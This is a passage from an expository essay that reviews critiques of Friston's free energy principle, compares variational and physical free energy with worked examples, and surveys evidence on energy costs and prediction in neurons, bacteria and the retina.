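In the main version of their argument, Friston and colleagues also assume a steady state, in which the probabilities of the system's states stay constant. The system's average motion then has two main parts. One takes the system towards more probable states, which are by definition less surprising. The other circulates among states of equal probability. A silica bead held by a single laser spot illustrates the first. When random collisions push the bead away from the centre, it tends to drift back to where it usually is, which reduces its surprise in this sense even though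 the bead represents nothing.

Friston and colleagues describe this motion as inference by assigning a belief to the most likely internal state for each sensory state. They define this belief as the actual distribution of external states given the sensory state, so it equals the posterior by definition, and free energy equals surprise. A drift towards probable states therefore also lowers free energy, and they interpret this drift as belief updating.

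The same mathematics covers steady states of both high and low entropy, so this derivation does not use the early argument's first premise, that an organism stays within a limited set of states. Friston and colleagues use low entropy only to pick out systems that resemble living things. They also point out that the labels can be swapped, with external states tracking internal ones, and in this sense the bacterium's surroundings also infer its state.

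Friston and colleagues ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the system's most likely paths match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy signals. This is more than a loose resemblance, but it is still a claim about which equations describe the system's motion.

### Errors in the original derivation

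Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined a derivation that Friston published in 2013. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. In one, internal and external states do not influence each other directly, while in the other, they are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known.

Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, four variables represent the external, sensory, active and internal states. The external and internal variables do not directly influence each other, but they still have a correlation of 0.15 given the values of the other two. This is because both have responded to earlier sensory and active states, which cannot be fully inferred from the present ones.

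Biehl and colleagues also disproved a central step called the free energy lemma. According to the lemma, there is always a free energy whose slope gives the motion of the internal and active states, and the belief used to define that free energy depends only on the internal states. They constructed systems that have both kinds of blanket but no such free energy.

Even where the lemma holds, the belief can be wrong. Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which the gap between the belief and the posterior can be arbitrarily large. Friston had argued that this gap has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, and therefore zero. But a slope of zero everywhere shows only that the gap is constant.

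Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They said that the principle applies only to systems that meet both blanket conditions, and acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit. They also argued that a roughly constant gap does not matter, whatever its size, because the slope of the free energy, and therefore the motion, stays the same, but they accepted that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

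This reply supports the description of the motion, but it doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are accurate. In the two-cause example, an agent that ignores its observation has a gap of 0.223 nats. An agent with that same gap after every observation would have a free energy with the right slope, but its beliefs could be as inaccurate as those of the agent that ignores its observation.

Friston and colleagues also stated their conclusion more cautiously in this reply. They claim only that the behaviour of a system settling into a steady state "can always be read as" approximate inference, not that the system minimises variational free energy. This reading applies on average, just as neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus.

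In the newer versions, the most likely internal state for a given blanket state encodes the belief, whatever the actual internal state is. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, which their technical critique does not cover. But they point out that this most likely state depends only on the blanket, and that the actual internal state may often be far from it. So it is unclear whether the belief belongs to the internal states or to the blanket.

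### Which systems meet the assumptions

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the newer assumptions on some of the simplest systems to which they could apply. The variables in these systems influence one another weakly and in direct proportion to their values. When the influences are very weak, an approximate statistical blanket exists as long as internal and external states don't influence each other directly. When the influences are slightly stronger, a dependence between internal and external states appears if the same blanket state affects both, unless the effects happen to cancel.

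The principle also requires that the circulating part of the motion does not link different groups of states. Aguilera and colleagues found that, in these systems, this requirement forces the four groups into a chain in which neighbors influence each other equally. Sensory states then cannot act directly on internal states, and active states cannot act directly on external ones. Living things usually interact with their surroundings much less symmetrically. Friston and colleagues allow the circulating part to link some groups, such as internal and active states, but Aguilera and colleagues found similar problems with that version.

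Their other main objection applies even to systems that meet these conditions. The slope of the free energy gives the average rate of change over all the times the system passes through a given blanket state, which differs from the rate at which the most likely state changes as the system follows its own history. In the symmetric chain, the average rate is zero to a first approximation, but the rate for the most likely state is not. At this level of approximation, the two rates agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. In simulations, a path calculated from the average rate drifted away at random, while the most likely state did not.

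Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average. Even if that were true, we could infer little from it about what any one organism does next, because that depends on the organism's own history.

Defenders of the principle accepted part of this critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but disputed the critics' treatment of surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, found the critics' derivations largely correct and agreed that the state-based version of the principle does not suit some simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

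Friston and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a version of this kind, in which the internal and external histories are independent given the starting states and the blanket's whole history. This independence follows from the absence of direct influence between them, without assuming a steady state, so it removes the difficulty about when a blanket exists.

Conditional independence does not show that a system represents its surroundings. If internal and external states are independent given the blanket, the internal states can hold no more information about the outside than the blanket does, and they may hold none. Friston and his colleagues need further assumptions to derive a belief for every sensory state, including that the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory states.

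### Describing a system as predictive

Another criticism, made by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, is that the literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. Judea Pearl introduced the term for probabilistic models, in which a blanket shows which variables a researcher can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets used in this way "Pearl blankets" and contrast them with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments.

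The confusion matters because a scientist can use a model to make inferences about a system that makes none itself, as when a meteorologist models a storm with Bayesian statistics. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the success of the mathematics does not justify treating the blanket as a real boundary without further philosophical premises. Kiefer and Hohwy dispute their view of the blankets in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle where a mind ends.

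Friston and his colleagues make a limited claim for the principle, comparing it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which describes how a ball moves but not how to throw one. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats that the principle is a general description of things defined in a particular way, not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. Researchers can test it only after adding a model of a particular organism. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proposes a link between the principle and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

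A description this general cannot support the claim that persisting systems come to build predictive models. If every system with a suitable boundary counts as inferring, that includes both a system that has just begun to learn and one that never will. To show that something drives an organism to build a better model, a researcher would have to identify a process, such as learning or natural selection, and show that it improves the organism's predictions. Friston and colleagues treat learning as a slower change in some of the system's states, which also lowers free energy. But this extends the same description to a longer timescale, and does not show that any particular organism's predictions will improve.

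In many applications of active inference, researchers build an agent that minimises free energy under a model they have written. Such an agent uses its model to predict, and Biehl and colleagues say their critique does not affect this work. But the researchers supplied the model and the rule for using it, so the agent's behaviour is not evidence that persistence alone would have produced either one.

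The argument does not rely on energy being scarce. A living system needs a continual supply of energy to stay out of equilibrium, but the derivation does not depend on how much it uses. If two organisms have the same probabilities for all their states and the same motion between them, they have the same beliefs and free energy under the principle, even if one eats ten times as much. Friston and colleagues suggest a link with metabolic efficiency, through complexity and Landauer's principle, but this requires a separate argument about the energy needed to change a belief.

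## Whether variational free energy measures energy

Linking Friston's principle to energy use requires some relation between variational free energy, which is in nats, and the free energy of physics, which is in joules. Lowering one does not necessarily lower the other, even though they share a name. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, warn that they are different quantities. Variational free energy depends on the probabilities of hidden causes, which an agent's internal states represent, while physical free energy depends on the probabilities of the internal states themselves.

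### The two formulas side by side

Each quantity is an average minus an entropy:

physical free energy = ⟨ε⟩ − kT H[p]

variational free energy = ⟨−ln p(o,c)⟩ − H[q]

The table compares the formulas term by term, where ε is the energy of a physical state, o is an observation and c is a possible cause of that observation.

| | Physical free energy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | p, of the system's own physical states | q, the agent's belief about causes |
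| First term | Average energy, in joules | Average improbability of observation and cause together, in nats |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the system's state, times kT | Uncertainty in the belief |
| Lowest at | Thermal equilibrium | The exact posterior |
| Excess over the minimum | kT D(p‖p_eq), which is recoverable work | D(q‖posterior), which is error in the belief |

When the agent in the two-cause example updates its belief, the first variational term falls from 1.609 to 1.194 nats and the belief's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 nats. Variational free energy, which is the first term minus the entropy, therefore falls from 0.916 to 0.693 nats. These figures would be the same for a bacterium, a brain or a computer.

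The two excesses differ in usefulness, as the last row of the table shows. A charged battery is useful because it has a large excess of physical free energy, whereas a large excess of variational free energy only means that an agent's belief is inaccurate.

### Why the formulas look alike

Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the thermodynamic concept of free energy in the nineteenth century, and he also proposed that perception relies on internal models of the world. Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that he never connected the two ideas. Other researchers connected them in 1995 with the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by reducing variational free energy.

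The first of Gottwald and Braun's two kinds, "free energy from constraints", is broader than physical free energy. It arises when someone knows the average of some quantity and wants the least biased distribution that fits it. One of their examples is a die whose average score is 2. The least biased distribution makes each number about 0.53 times as likely as the number below it, so a 1 comes up 48 per cent of the time and a 6 only 2 per cent. This distribution has the same exponential form as that of a gas over its energy levels, with dots in place of energy, and the matching free energy is measured in dots. Physical free energy is the special case in which the quantity is energy. Ortega and Braun's trade-off between utility and information is another special case.

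Variational free energy is of the second kind. It is used to find a posterior, and the answer does not have to match any measured average. One can always define an "energy" that turns one formula into the other, but as Gottwald and Braun say, this does not explain why such an energy should exist.

They also note that many other error measures have the same minimum. An agent that holds the exact posterior therefore minimises all of them at once, so its success is not evidence that its energy use follows any one of them.

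Active inference may not have a single free energy to convert into joules. An agent that acts needs preferences as well as a model, and Gottwald and Braun found that published versions of active inference combine the two in different ways, which lead to different behaviour in simple simulations. In the most common version, the agent minimises one function to form beliefs and a different one to choose actions.

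### Storing a belief in a physical system

Variational free energy constrains energy use only if the agent stores its belief in something physical and changing that belief takes work. The amount of work depends on the method of storage.

Suppose the agent stores its belief in a memory with two states of equal energy, and the probability of finding the memory in state A equals the belief in A. Before the observation, the memory is at equilibrium, so this probability is 0.5. Raising it to 0.8 takes work of at least kT times the relative entropy between the two distributions, or 0.193 kT. This minimum equals the belief's complexity in nats times kT. It is also the least work that one of Still's engines would need to record the observation this reliably.

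Even in this favourable case, variational free energy falls by 0.223 nats while the memory's physical free energy rises by 0.193 kT. That increase is stored work, which is lost if the memory simply relaxes back to the prior.

If the same belief is stored in other ways, the minimum energy needed to update it no longer matches the complexity. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 molecules that can each take one of two forms with equal energy, and the fraction in form A represents the belief. Moving from 500 to 800 molecules in form A takes at least 193 kT, about the energy of ten molecules of ATP. If 600 molecules in form A represented a belief of 0.8 instead, the minimum for the same update would be only 20 kT. A computer that stores the new belief by overwriting eight random bits needs at least 5.5 kT, whether that belief is 0.8 or 0.51, although the update to 0.51 has a complexity of only 0.0002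 nats.

In Sengupta and colleagues' account, the internal states encode the belief's parameters, as the molecules and the eight-bit number do. One example they suggest is the proportions of different molecules in a cell compartment. The work needed to change a belief then depends on both the belief and how it is encoded.

### Complexity as a metabolic cost

Sengupta and colleagues sought a general connection that would not depend on the details of the code. They call their result the complexity minimisation lemma. The proof has four steps:

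1. Variational free energy is the sum of complexity and inaccuracy.
2. Without sensory input there is nothing to explain, so only complexity remains. It is lowest, at zero, when the belief equals the prior.
3. A physical system that receives no input for long enough settles into equilibrium, where its Helmholtz free energy (physical free energy at constant temperature and volume) is lowest.
4. The internal state that encodes the prior is therefore also the state with the lowest Helmholtz free energy.

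The argument depends on the assumption that a brain without input reaches thermal equilibrium and that its equilibrium state encodes its prior beliefs. But a living neuron that receives no signals does not reach equilibrium, because it keeps using ATP to pump ions and maintain its membrane voltage. Sengupta and colleagues allow for a steady state away from equilibrium, but the theorem behind the third step holds only at equilibrium. A steady state that needs a constant supply of energy does not have to minimise Helmholtz free energy.

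If the assumption holds, the lemma shows that complexity and metabolic cost "share the same minimum", but not that they rise together away from it. Both codes for the 1,000 molecules satisfy the lemma, because in both the equilibrium, 500 molecules in each form, represents the prior. Yet one code requires almost ten times as much work as the other for the same update.

In the two-cause example, moving from the prior to the posterior lowers variational free energy but raises complexity from 0 to 0.193 nats. If complexity determines how much energy the agent needs, the agent saves the most energy by never updating its belief. It updates only because inaccuracy falls by 0.416 nats, so it must need accuracy for some reason other than saving energy. Sengupta and colleagues accept this, since they claim metabolic efficiency only "for a given level of accuracy". Still and colleagues needed a similar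 condition when they compared systems at a desired level of memory.

Saving energy can also conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose each nat of complexity takes kT of work, and each nat of accuracy brings the agent some amount of energy, perhaps by helping it find food. If that amount is kT, the belief in A that leaves the agent with the most energy is the exact posterior, 0.8. If a nat of accuracy brings half as much, the best belief is 0.67, and if it brings twice as much, the best belief is 0.94. Variational free energy gives complexity and accuracy equal weight, which is right for inference. To maximise its energy, an agent would have to weight complexity by the work it takes and accuracy by the energy it brings.

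Two agents can also have the same variational free energy but different complexity. If the observation in the example had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, its surprise and the free energy of the exact posterior would both still be 0.693 nats, but the complexity would be 0.368 nats, almost twice its original value. So variational free energy would not measure energy use even if complexity did.

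The lemma's weaker implication, that a good prior reduces updating, is more plausible. Suppose A is the cause nine times in ten, with the original observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that expects A and B equally often has a complexity of 0.193 nats after every observation. An agent with the correct prior averages 0.073 nats, because most observations confirm what it already believed. A well-chosen prior policy brings the same benefit in Ortega and Braun's theory. The better prior saves energy only if the agent's physical memory also rests in a state that represents it, and if reaching that state used less energy than the prior saves.

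Later papers differ in how firmly they state the connection. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, from 2014, says that a model's complexity and the resources it needs will be closely correlated "under plausible assumptions" about how neurons implement it. Its reasons are that a model with more parameters needs more neurons and that, if neurons signal prediction errors, better predictions mean less activity. Both are testable claims about how brains work, and neither follows from the lemma. *New Perspectives on Spontaneous Brain Activity*, from 2016, drops the qualification and says that minimising variational free energy "necessarily entails a metabolically efficient encoding".

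### Surprise as a potential energy

Another approach starts from the motion of physical states and does not mention the complexity of beliefs. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, describes a system's average motion using the probabilities of its states at steady state. In the simplest case, the average velocity is

−Γ∇ℑ + Q∇ℑ, with ℑ = −ln p.

Here ℑ is the surprise of a state, ∇ℑ is its slope, Γ is the strength of the noise and Q describes circulation among equally probable states. If the noise is purely thermal, Γ equals the system's mobility (its speed per unit of force) times kT. The first term is then the velocity that a force would produce if the state's energy were kT ℑ. Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston continued this approach in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (2020), where they relate the energetics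 of internal states to the inference they attribute to those states.

In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston and his colleagues interpret this motion as belief updating by identifying the steady-state distribution with the agent's generative model, which relates causes to observations.

At thermal equilibrium, surprise measures energy. For example, when a bead in a laser trap moves to a point where its energy is 2 kT higher, the surprise of its position rises by two nats. But the bead's energy depends on its own position, not on a belief about anything else.

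The conversion fails when something keeps the system away from equilibrium, as in every living thing. For example, the two-state system has an energy gap of kT ln 9, or 2.20 kT. If the signal switches at the same rate as the system leaves its matching state, a match is only five times as likely as a mismatch at steady state. The mismatched state then has 1.61 nats more surprise, which would convert to 1.61 kT, well below the actual gap.

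Surprise can also stay the same when energy use changes. A particle that hops around a ring of three sites with equal energies, without a power supply, spends a third of its time at each site. If a motor drives it so that clockwise hops happen ten times as often as anticlockwise ones, it still spends a third of its time at each site, and each site still has a surprise of 1.10 nats, but every clockwise hop now releases 2.3 kT of heat. The two cases differ only in the circulation, so a researcher would need to know the motion and the driving force, as well as the steady-state probabilities, to calculate the heat.

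### Do organisms have a steady state?

Even the limited connection at steady state applies only to systems that have a steady state. In *Non-equilibrium thermodynamics and the free energy principle in biology*, Colombo and Palacios (2021) doubt that most organisms have one. They examine three assumptions in the free energy principle's statistical physics.

One assumption is that a scientist can list in advance every state an organism could occupy. Physicists can do this for a gas because its basic variables stay the same, but in biology, development and evolution keep changing which variables matter.

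Another assumption is ergodicity, which means a system's long-run share of time in each state equals a fixed probability. Colombo and Palacios argue that these shares must settle within a realistic time, not just eventually. Even for a small sample of thin hydrogen gas, settling can take longer than the age of the universe. Living things are also products of a particular history, which rules out most of the states they could otherwise have explored.

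Finally, the principle treats an organism's healthy condition as an attractor, a set of states to which the system tends to return. Models of gene networks often have many attractors, and most of them match no known cell type. Researchers therefore need biological evidence to decide which attractors are meaningful. Colombo and Palacios conclude that the principle becomes general by leaving out the details that would make it realistic.

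Defenders have replied that organisms need only be "locally" ergodic, returning repeatedly to a limited set of states. Colombo and Palacios answer that this informal idea may be too weak to support the principle's proofs. They also consider the reply that all science simplifies. The standard predator-prey model is extremely simple, but Vito Volterra used it to fit data on Adriatic fish catches. Colombo and Palacios say that the principle's simplifications have not proved useful in this way. Neuroscientists do use variational free energy to choose between models of brain scans, but its usefulness as a statistical tool gives no reason to think that brains minimise it.

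The version of the principle based on whole paths avoids much of this criticism because it does not assume a steady state. But without a steady state, it has no fixed distribution whose surprise could serve as a potential energy, so it needs a different link to thermodynamics.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) renew the objection to fixed lists of states. They distinguish two tendencies of entropy, a local one that produces variation and a global one that makes things uniform and stable. In their alternative account, living systems balance the two, and some disorganisation lets an organism reorganise in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand.

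### Accounting for energy separately

In *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (2024), Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith accept that "energy" has two meanings in this literature. They credit the 2013 lemma with showing that accurate predictions save energy by avoiding changes of state that use a lot of it. But they object that later work treated food as just another preferred observation, so its models could not distinguish an agent looking for energy from one pursuing some other goal.

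They describe an agent as a system that exchanges bits with its environment across a boundary. The energy it uses to process n boundary bits is

f(n) × b × kT.

The function f(n) counts the irreversible operations and is at least n, since the agent must write its output. The factor b measures inefficiency and cannot be lower than ln 2, the value in Landauer's bound. Fields and colleagues write b as β, but it is neither 1/kT nor Ortega and Braun's parameter. They estimate that molecular switches powered by ATP are about ten times less efficient than the bound. Eight bits would then take at least 55 kT, or the energy from nearly three molecules of ATP. They also put modern semiconductors close to the bound, which is hard to reconcile with Jun and colleagues' figure of roughly 1,000 kT per switching operation.

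The argument uses Landauer's bound and a count of irreversible operations, and variational free energy does not appear in the formula. Two agents that process the same number of bits in the same way use the same energy, even if only one has accurate beliefs. Better predictions would reduce energy use only if they let the agent process fewer bits or perform fewer irreversible operations.

Fields and colleagues then ask how an agent could manage a limited energy supply. They prove that a system with only one process for measuring and acting on its surroundings cannot control its own energy flow, because the process fixes how much energy it needs. Only a system with several parts can give one part more energy by giving another less.

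Fields and colleagues propose that natural selection favours a central controller that distributes energy, provided the supply changes slowly compared with other inputs. To prevent the controller from competing with the other parts, it must be their only source of energy and must get all its information about the outside world through them. It can therefore learn only how its allocations affect the energy it later receives. As a result, the agent learns to predict its future energy supply and gives low priority to gathering information that doesn't help it find energy. They argue that this also explains why an animal doesn't stay in a dark room, where it would starve.

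In this argument, unlike the others in this section, scarce energy gives an agent a reason to predict something. But the agent predicts only its energy supply, and the conclusion depends on natural selection producing this particular design, a result that Fields and colleagues do not derive from their energy formula. They suggest that their account explains why carnivores, whose food is hard to find, live more riskily than plants in a stable climate. They support this with general reasoning about how carnivores and plants live, and do not measure the energy use or variational free energy of either.

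## Energy and prediction in cells and neurons

Some single-celled organisms prepare for changes in their surroundings before they happen, and animals' eyes hold information about where a moving object is going. These examples show that living things predict, but not that they do so to save energy. One way to study the question is to measure how much energy they use per bit of information.

### Energy per bit in neurons

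Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured the light-sensitive cells of four fly species. They showed each cell the same random flicker many times and recorded its voltage. They took the average response as the signal and the variation around it as the noise, then used both to calculate how many bits per second the cell transmitted. They also measured the membrane's voltage and electrical resistance to calculate how much ATP the cell needed to pump ions back across it.

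In bright light, a blowfly's photoreceptor transmitted 955 bits per second and used about 7 billion molecules of ATP per second, or 7.3 million per bit. A separate estimate from the retina's oxygen consumption gives nearly the same ATP use. A chemical synapse, where one neuron passes a signal to another, needs about 10,000 molecules of ATP per bit, which is still far above Landauer's bound.

Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, explain part of the gap. Moving information has no fundamental minimum energy, but a cell has to move it quickly through membranes and salty water, against thermal noise. For an electrical signal between two ion channels in a membrane, they found a minimum of

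π ln 2 × r²/(σ_I σ_O)

in units of kT per bit, where r is the distance and σ_I and σ_O are the sizes of the sender and the receiver. The formula holds up to a distance that depends on the signal's frequency, beyond which the energy rises exponentially. The table applies it to channels 5 nanometres in size and 1 micrometre apart, and counts 20 kT per molecule of ATP.

| Process | Energy per bit (kT) | ATP molecules per bit | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
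|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's bound | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Sending a bit 1 micrometre electrically (calculated minimum) | 87,000 | 4,400 | 130,000 |
| Sending a bit across a chemical synapse | 200,000 | 10,000 | 290,000 |
| Transmitting a bit in a blowfly photoreceptor | 150 million | 7.3 million | 210 million |

*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* disagrees sharply with these figures. It puts the human brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times as much. But at body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or about nine billion per neuron, while the fastest fly photoreceptors transmit about a thousand bits per second. The estimated limit is so high because the paper assumes that each new stretch of a neuron's voltage erases all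 the information in the previous one. The paper calls the result "merely a rough reference".

The gap matters for any argument that relies on the thermodynamic minimum. Suppose all 955 bits that the blowfly's photoreceptor transmits each second were nostalgia, information that does not help predict the signal. By Still and colleagues' bound, the cell would then waste at least 660 kT per second, the energy from about 33 of the 7 billion ATP molecules it uses in that time. Saving so little energy could hardly affect the fly's survival or reproduction enough for natural selection to favor it.

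If each bit takes millions of ATP molecules, though, an animal can save a lot of energy by transmitting fewer bits, and it should keep the ones it can use. This is a different argument because it depends on ion pumps and membranes, not on the second law. Bryant and Machta's formula, for instance, gives the same minimum energy for a bit that predicts the future as for one that does not. The saving is also smaller than one would calculate from the average energy per bit, because a photoreceptor uses about 20 per cent of its maximum power even in the dark, when it has nothing to transmit.

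### Prediction in single cells

In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which single-celled organisms anticipated a change in oxygen or the arrival of a sugar. Anticipating such changes can make a cell grow faster, but only if it can predict further ahead than the time it needs to respond. Tjalma and colleagues asked how well a cell can predict with limited proteins and energy.

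The first model is a push-pull network, a common arrangement in cells. Receptors bind molecules from outside the cell. Bound receptors cause "readout" proteins inside the cell to gain a phosphate group from ATP, and another reaction later removes the phosphate. The number of readouts carrying phosphate is the cell's record of the recent concentration of the outside molecules. How long a readout keeps its phosphate sets the integration time, the period over which the cell averages that concentration.

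They first considered a concentration whose future depends on its past only through its present value. For such a signal, the memory that predicts best for its size is a copy of the latest value. A push-pull network can approach this by shortening its integration time, but its ATP use per second rises without limit as that time approaches zero.

Even if ATP use did not matter, copying the latest value would make poor use of the cell's proteins. Each readout can store one measurement of a receptor, and a receptor gives a fresh measurement only after its bound molecule has had time to leave. With 10,000 proteins and no averaging, the cell does best with 5,000 receptors and 5,000 readouts, which give 5,000 independent measurements. If it averages over three times the receptor's memory time, each receptor can supply four measurements, so 2,000 receptors and 8,000 readouts give 8,000 measurements.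 The oldest measurements have lost only about 3 per cent of their correlation with the future, because in the model the concentration changes 100 times more slowly than the receptors.

As the averaging time grows, the loss from using old measurements eventually outweighs the gain from having more of them, so the network that predicts best for a given number of proteins averages for an intermediate time. A network that stores as much information as possible about the past averages for even longer but predicts less well. Storing information about the past with the fewest resources therefore does not give the best predictions, and the most predictive bits take the most resources to obtain.

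The information bottleneck ranks memories by how much they predict for each bit they store, but a cell is limited by proteins, time and energy, not bits. Tjalma and colleagues consider prediction per unit of protein and energy a more likely measure of fitness. The best network by that measure stores some information that a bottleneck would discard.

### How *E. coli* follows a gradient

The second model concerns the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards food by sensing whether the concentration of an attractant is rising or falling. When attractant molecules bind to its receptors, the receptors quickly become less active. A slower chemical change, methylation, then restores their activity. The methylation level stores the recent average concentration, so the receptors' activity reflects the difference between the present concentration and that average.

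Tjalma and colleagues showed that this is a good design for predicting how the concentration will change next. *E. coli* meets a very wide range of background concentrations, so the current concentration is almost useless for predicting whether it is about to rise. The current rate of change is a better predictor because the bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction for about 0.9 seconds.

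The cell would predict best by measuring that rate at a single instant, but methylation would then have to be so fast that it cancelled the receptors' response immediately. The remaining signal would be too weak to distinguish from the random noise of the cell's own chemistry. Slower methylation gives a stronger signal, but about an older change. A cell with more proteins has less noise, so it can use faster methylation and predict better.

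The researchers compared the model with measured values for *E. coli*: 5,000 receptor units, 5,000 readout proteins and a methylation time of 10 seconds. These values are close to the best possible in shallow gradients, where the concentration rises by at most about 22 per cent per millimetre. There, a typical 0.9-second swim changes the concentration by only about 0.2 per cent, so the cell needs a long methylation time to detect the change. In steeper gradients, a shorter time would be better, and the real bacterium stores more information about the past than the best design would, but less about the future.

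Tjalma and colleagues conclude that evolution has optimised the system for predicting changes in shallow gradients. The match is suggestive, but it depends on a model of the signal, because nobody knows the full statistics of the concentrations that *E. coli* meets in nature. The calculation also counts only proteins and leaves out the ATP needed to run the system. *E. coli* predicts because it has to find food, and the calculation shows that a limited supply of proteins shapes how it predicts, but not that a shortage of energy made it predict.

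*Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature Physics* paper reporting that the random arrival of molecules does not limit how accurately *E. coli* senses chemicals. This fits the model of Tjalma and colleagues, in which the important noise arises inside the cell, where more proteins could reduce it.

A swimming bacterium affects what it senses next, like the agents that Fiderer and colleagues studied. Tjalma and colleagues could largely ignore this effect because in shallow gradients the signal hardly changes how the bacterium swims. They also warn that the best design for a task may not be the best one for prediction.

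### Molecular sensors

A single molecule can also act as a sensor. Marzen and Crutchfield modelled an ion channel that opens when n molecules bind to it together and closes when they leave. A channel with a higher n, called its cooperativity, behaves more like a switch. In their example, the concentration of these molecules alternates between 0.5 and 2 units. At n = 2, once the channel settles, it is open 20 per cent of the time at the low concentration and 80 per cent at the high one. At n = 5, the figures are 3 and 97 per cent.

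The channel's power use rose roughly in proportion to n, while its information about the future concentration rose at first and then levelled off, so an n of about 5 may be better than 10 or more. At n = 2, about 99 per cent of that information was about the present concentration, which would last for a while, and only 1 per cent was about when the concentration would change.

To find the best cooperativity, n, Marzen and Crutchfield assumed that each unit of information about the future brings the organism a fixed amount of energy, then subtracted the energy the channel uses. Only this assumed reward pushes the sensor towards prediction. When the reward is high, the best channel has high cooperativity, but if the reward falls far enough, the best n drops suddenly to zero. A channel with n = 0 opens and closes at the same rate whatever the concentration, so it predicts nothing, like the two-state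 system with no energy gap.

At intermediate rewards, the result also depends on history. A channel that adapts by small improvements keeps a high n as the reward falls and a low n as it rises, because switching would require passing through a worse design. A sensor that adapts gradually to save energy can therefore end up with a design that suits past conditions better than present ones.

Marzen and Crutchfield also use John Kelly's mathematics of betting to describe how prediction can help organisms reproduce, whether or not energy is scarce. Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and every organism must adopt a form that can reproduce in only one kind of year. Without a cue, the population grows fastest in the long run if half adopt each form. With a cue that is right nine times in ten, it grows fastest if nine tenths adopt the form that suits the predicted weather. Its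 average growth factor per generation is then 1.44 times as high as without the cue. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.368, which equals the information, in nats, that the cue carries about the coming year.

### Predictive information in the retina

Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, directly tested how well neurons predict. They placed pieces of salamander retina on an array of 252 electrodes and recorded from ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. Two experiments gave 49 and 53 identifiable cells. They showed the retina a dark bar that moved like a weight on a spring while random kicks disturbed it, so its path was partly predictable.

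For this motion, the researchers could calculate the most information that any memory of a given size could provide about the bar's future. Memories of the same size can provide very different amounts, depending on what they store. In one example, 0.42 bits about the bar's present motion gave 0.40 bits about its motion a sixtieth of a second later if they mostly described its position, but only 0.18 bits if they mostly described its velocity.

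To measure how much information the cells' activity carried about the future, the researchers needed to show the same future many times after different pasts. They made 30 short paths and led up to each one in 100 different ways. The activity carried predictive information if it differed according to which future was coming, just before the paths joined.

One group of five cells held 0.11 bits of information about the past. A memory of that size could hold at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the cells reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that limit. Each of the 53 cells in one recording belonged to at least one group that came close to the limit.

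The error range is wide enough to include groups that reach only 60 per cent of the limit, and many groups were further from it. Each cell belongs to about 270,000 possible groups of five, and choosing the best of many uncertain estimates tends to favour overestimates. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the brain could find nearly optimal groups than that the whole retina is nearly optimal. Palmer and colleagues expected random groups to do worse, and pointed out that the groups that matter are those that later neurons combine.

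They also measured how well the cells' activity predicted the same cells' later activity. For groups of nine cells, the prediction was best and reached furthest ahead when the retina was shown a film of swimming fish. With a randomly flickering checkerboard, the cells' activity became unpredictable within a few frames. The predictability therefore came from the scene, not from a rhythm inside the retina.

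### Reasons to predict besides saving energy

Palmer and colleagues measured efficiency as how many bits the cells carried about the future for a given number of bits about the past, and did not measure energy. The cells would have been equally close to the limit if each of their electrical pulses had used ten times as much ATP, so the result cannot show that saving energy caused them to predict.

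A more immediate reason to predict is the delay before an action, which Bialek and colleagues emphasised. The salamander's retina takes 50 to 80 milliseconds to process an image (Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer, 2017, *Learning to read out predictive information in early visual processing*), and moving a muscle takes further time. An animal would have to make up for this delay even if it had unlimited energy.

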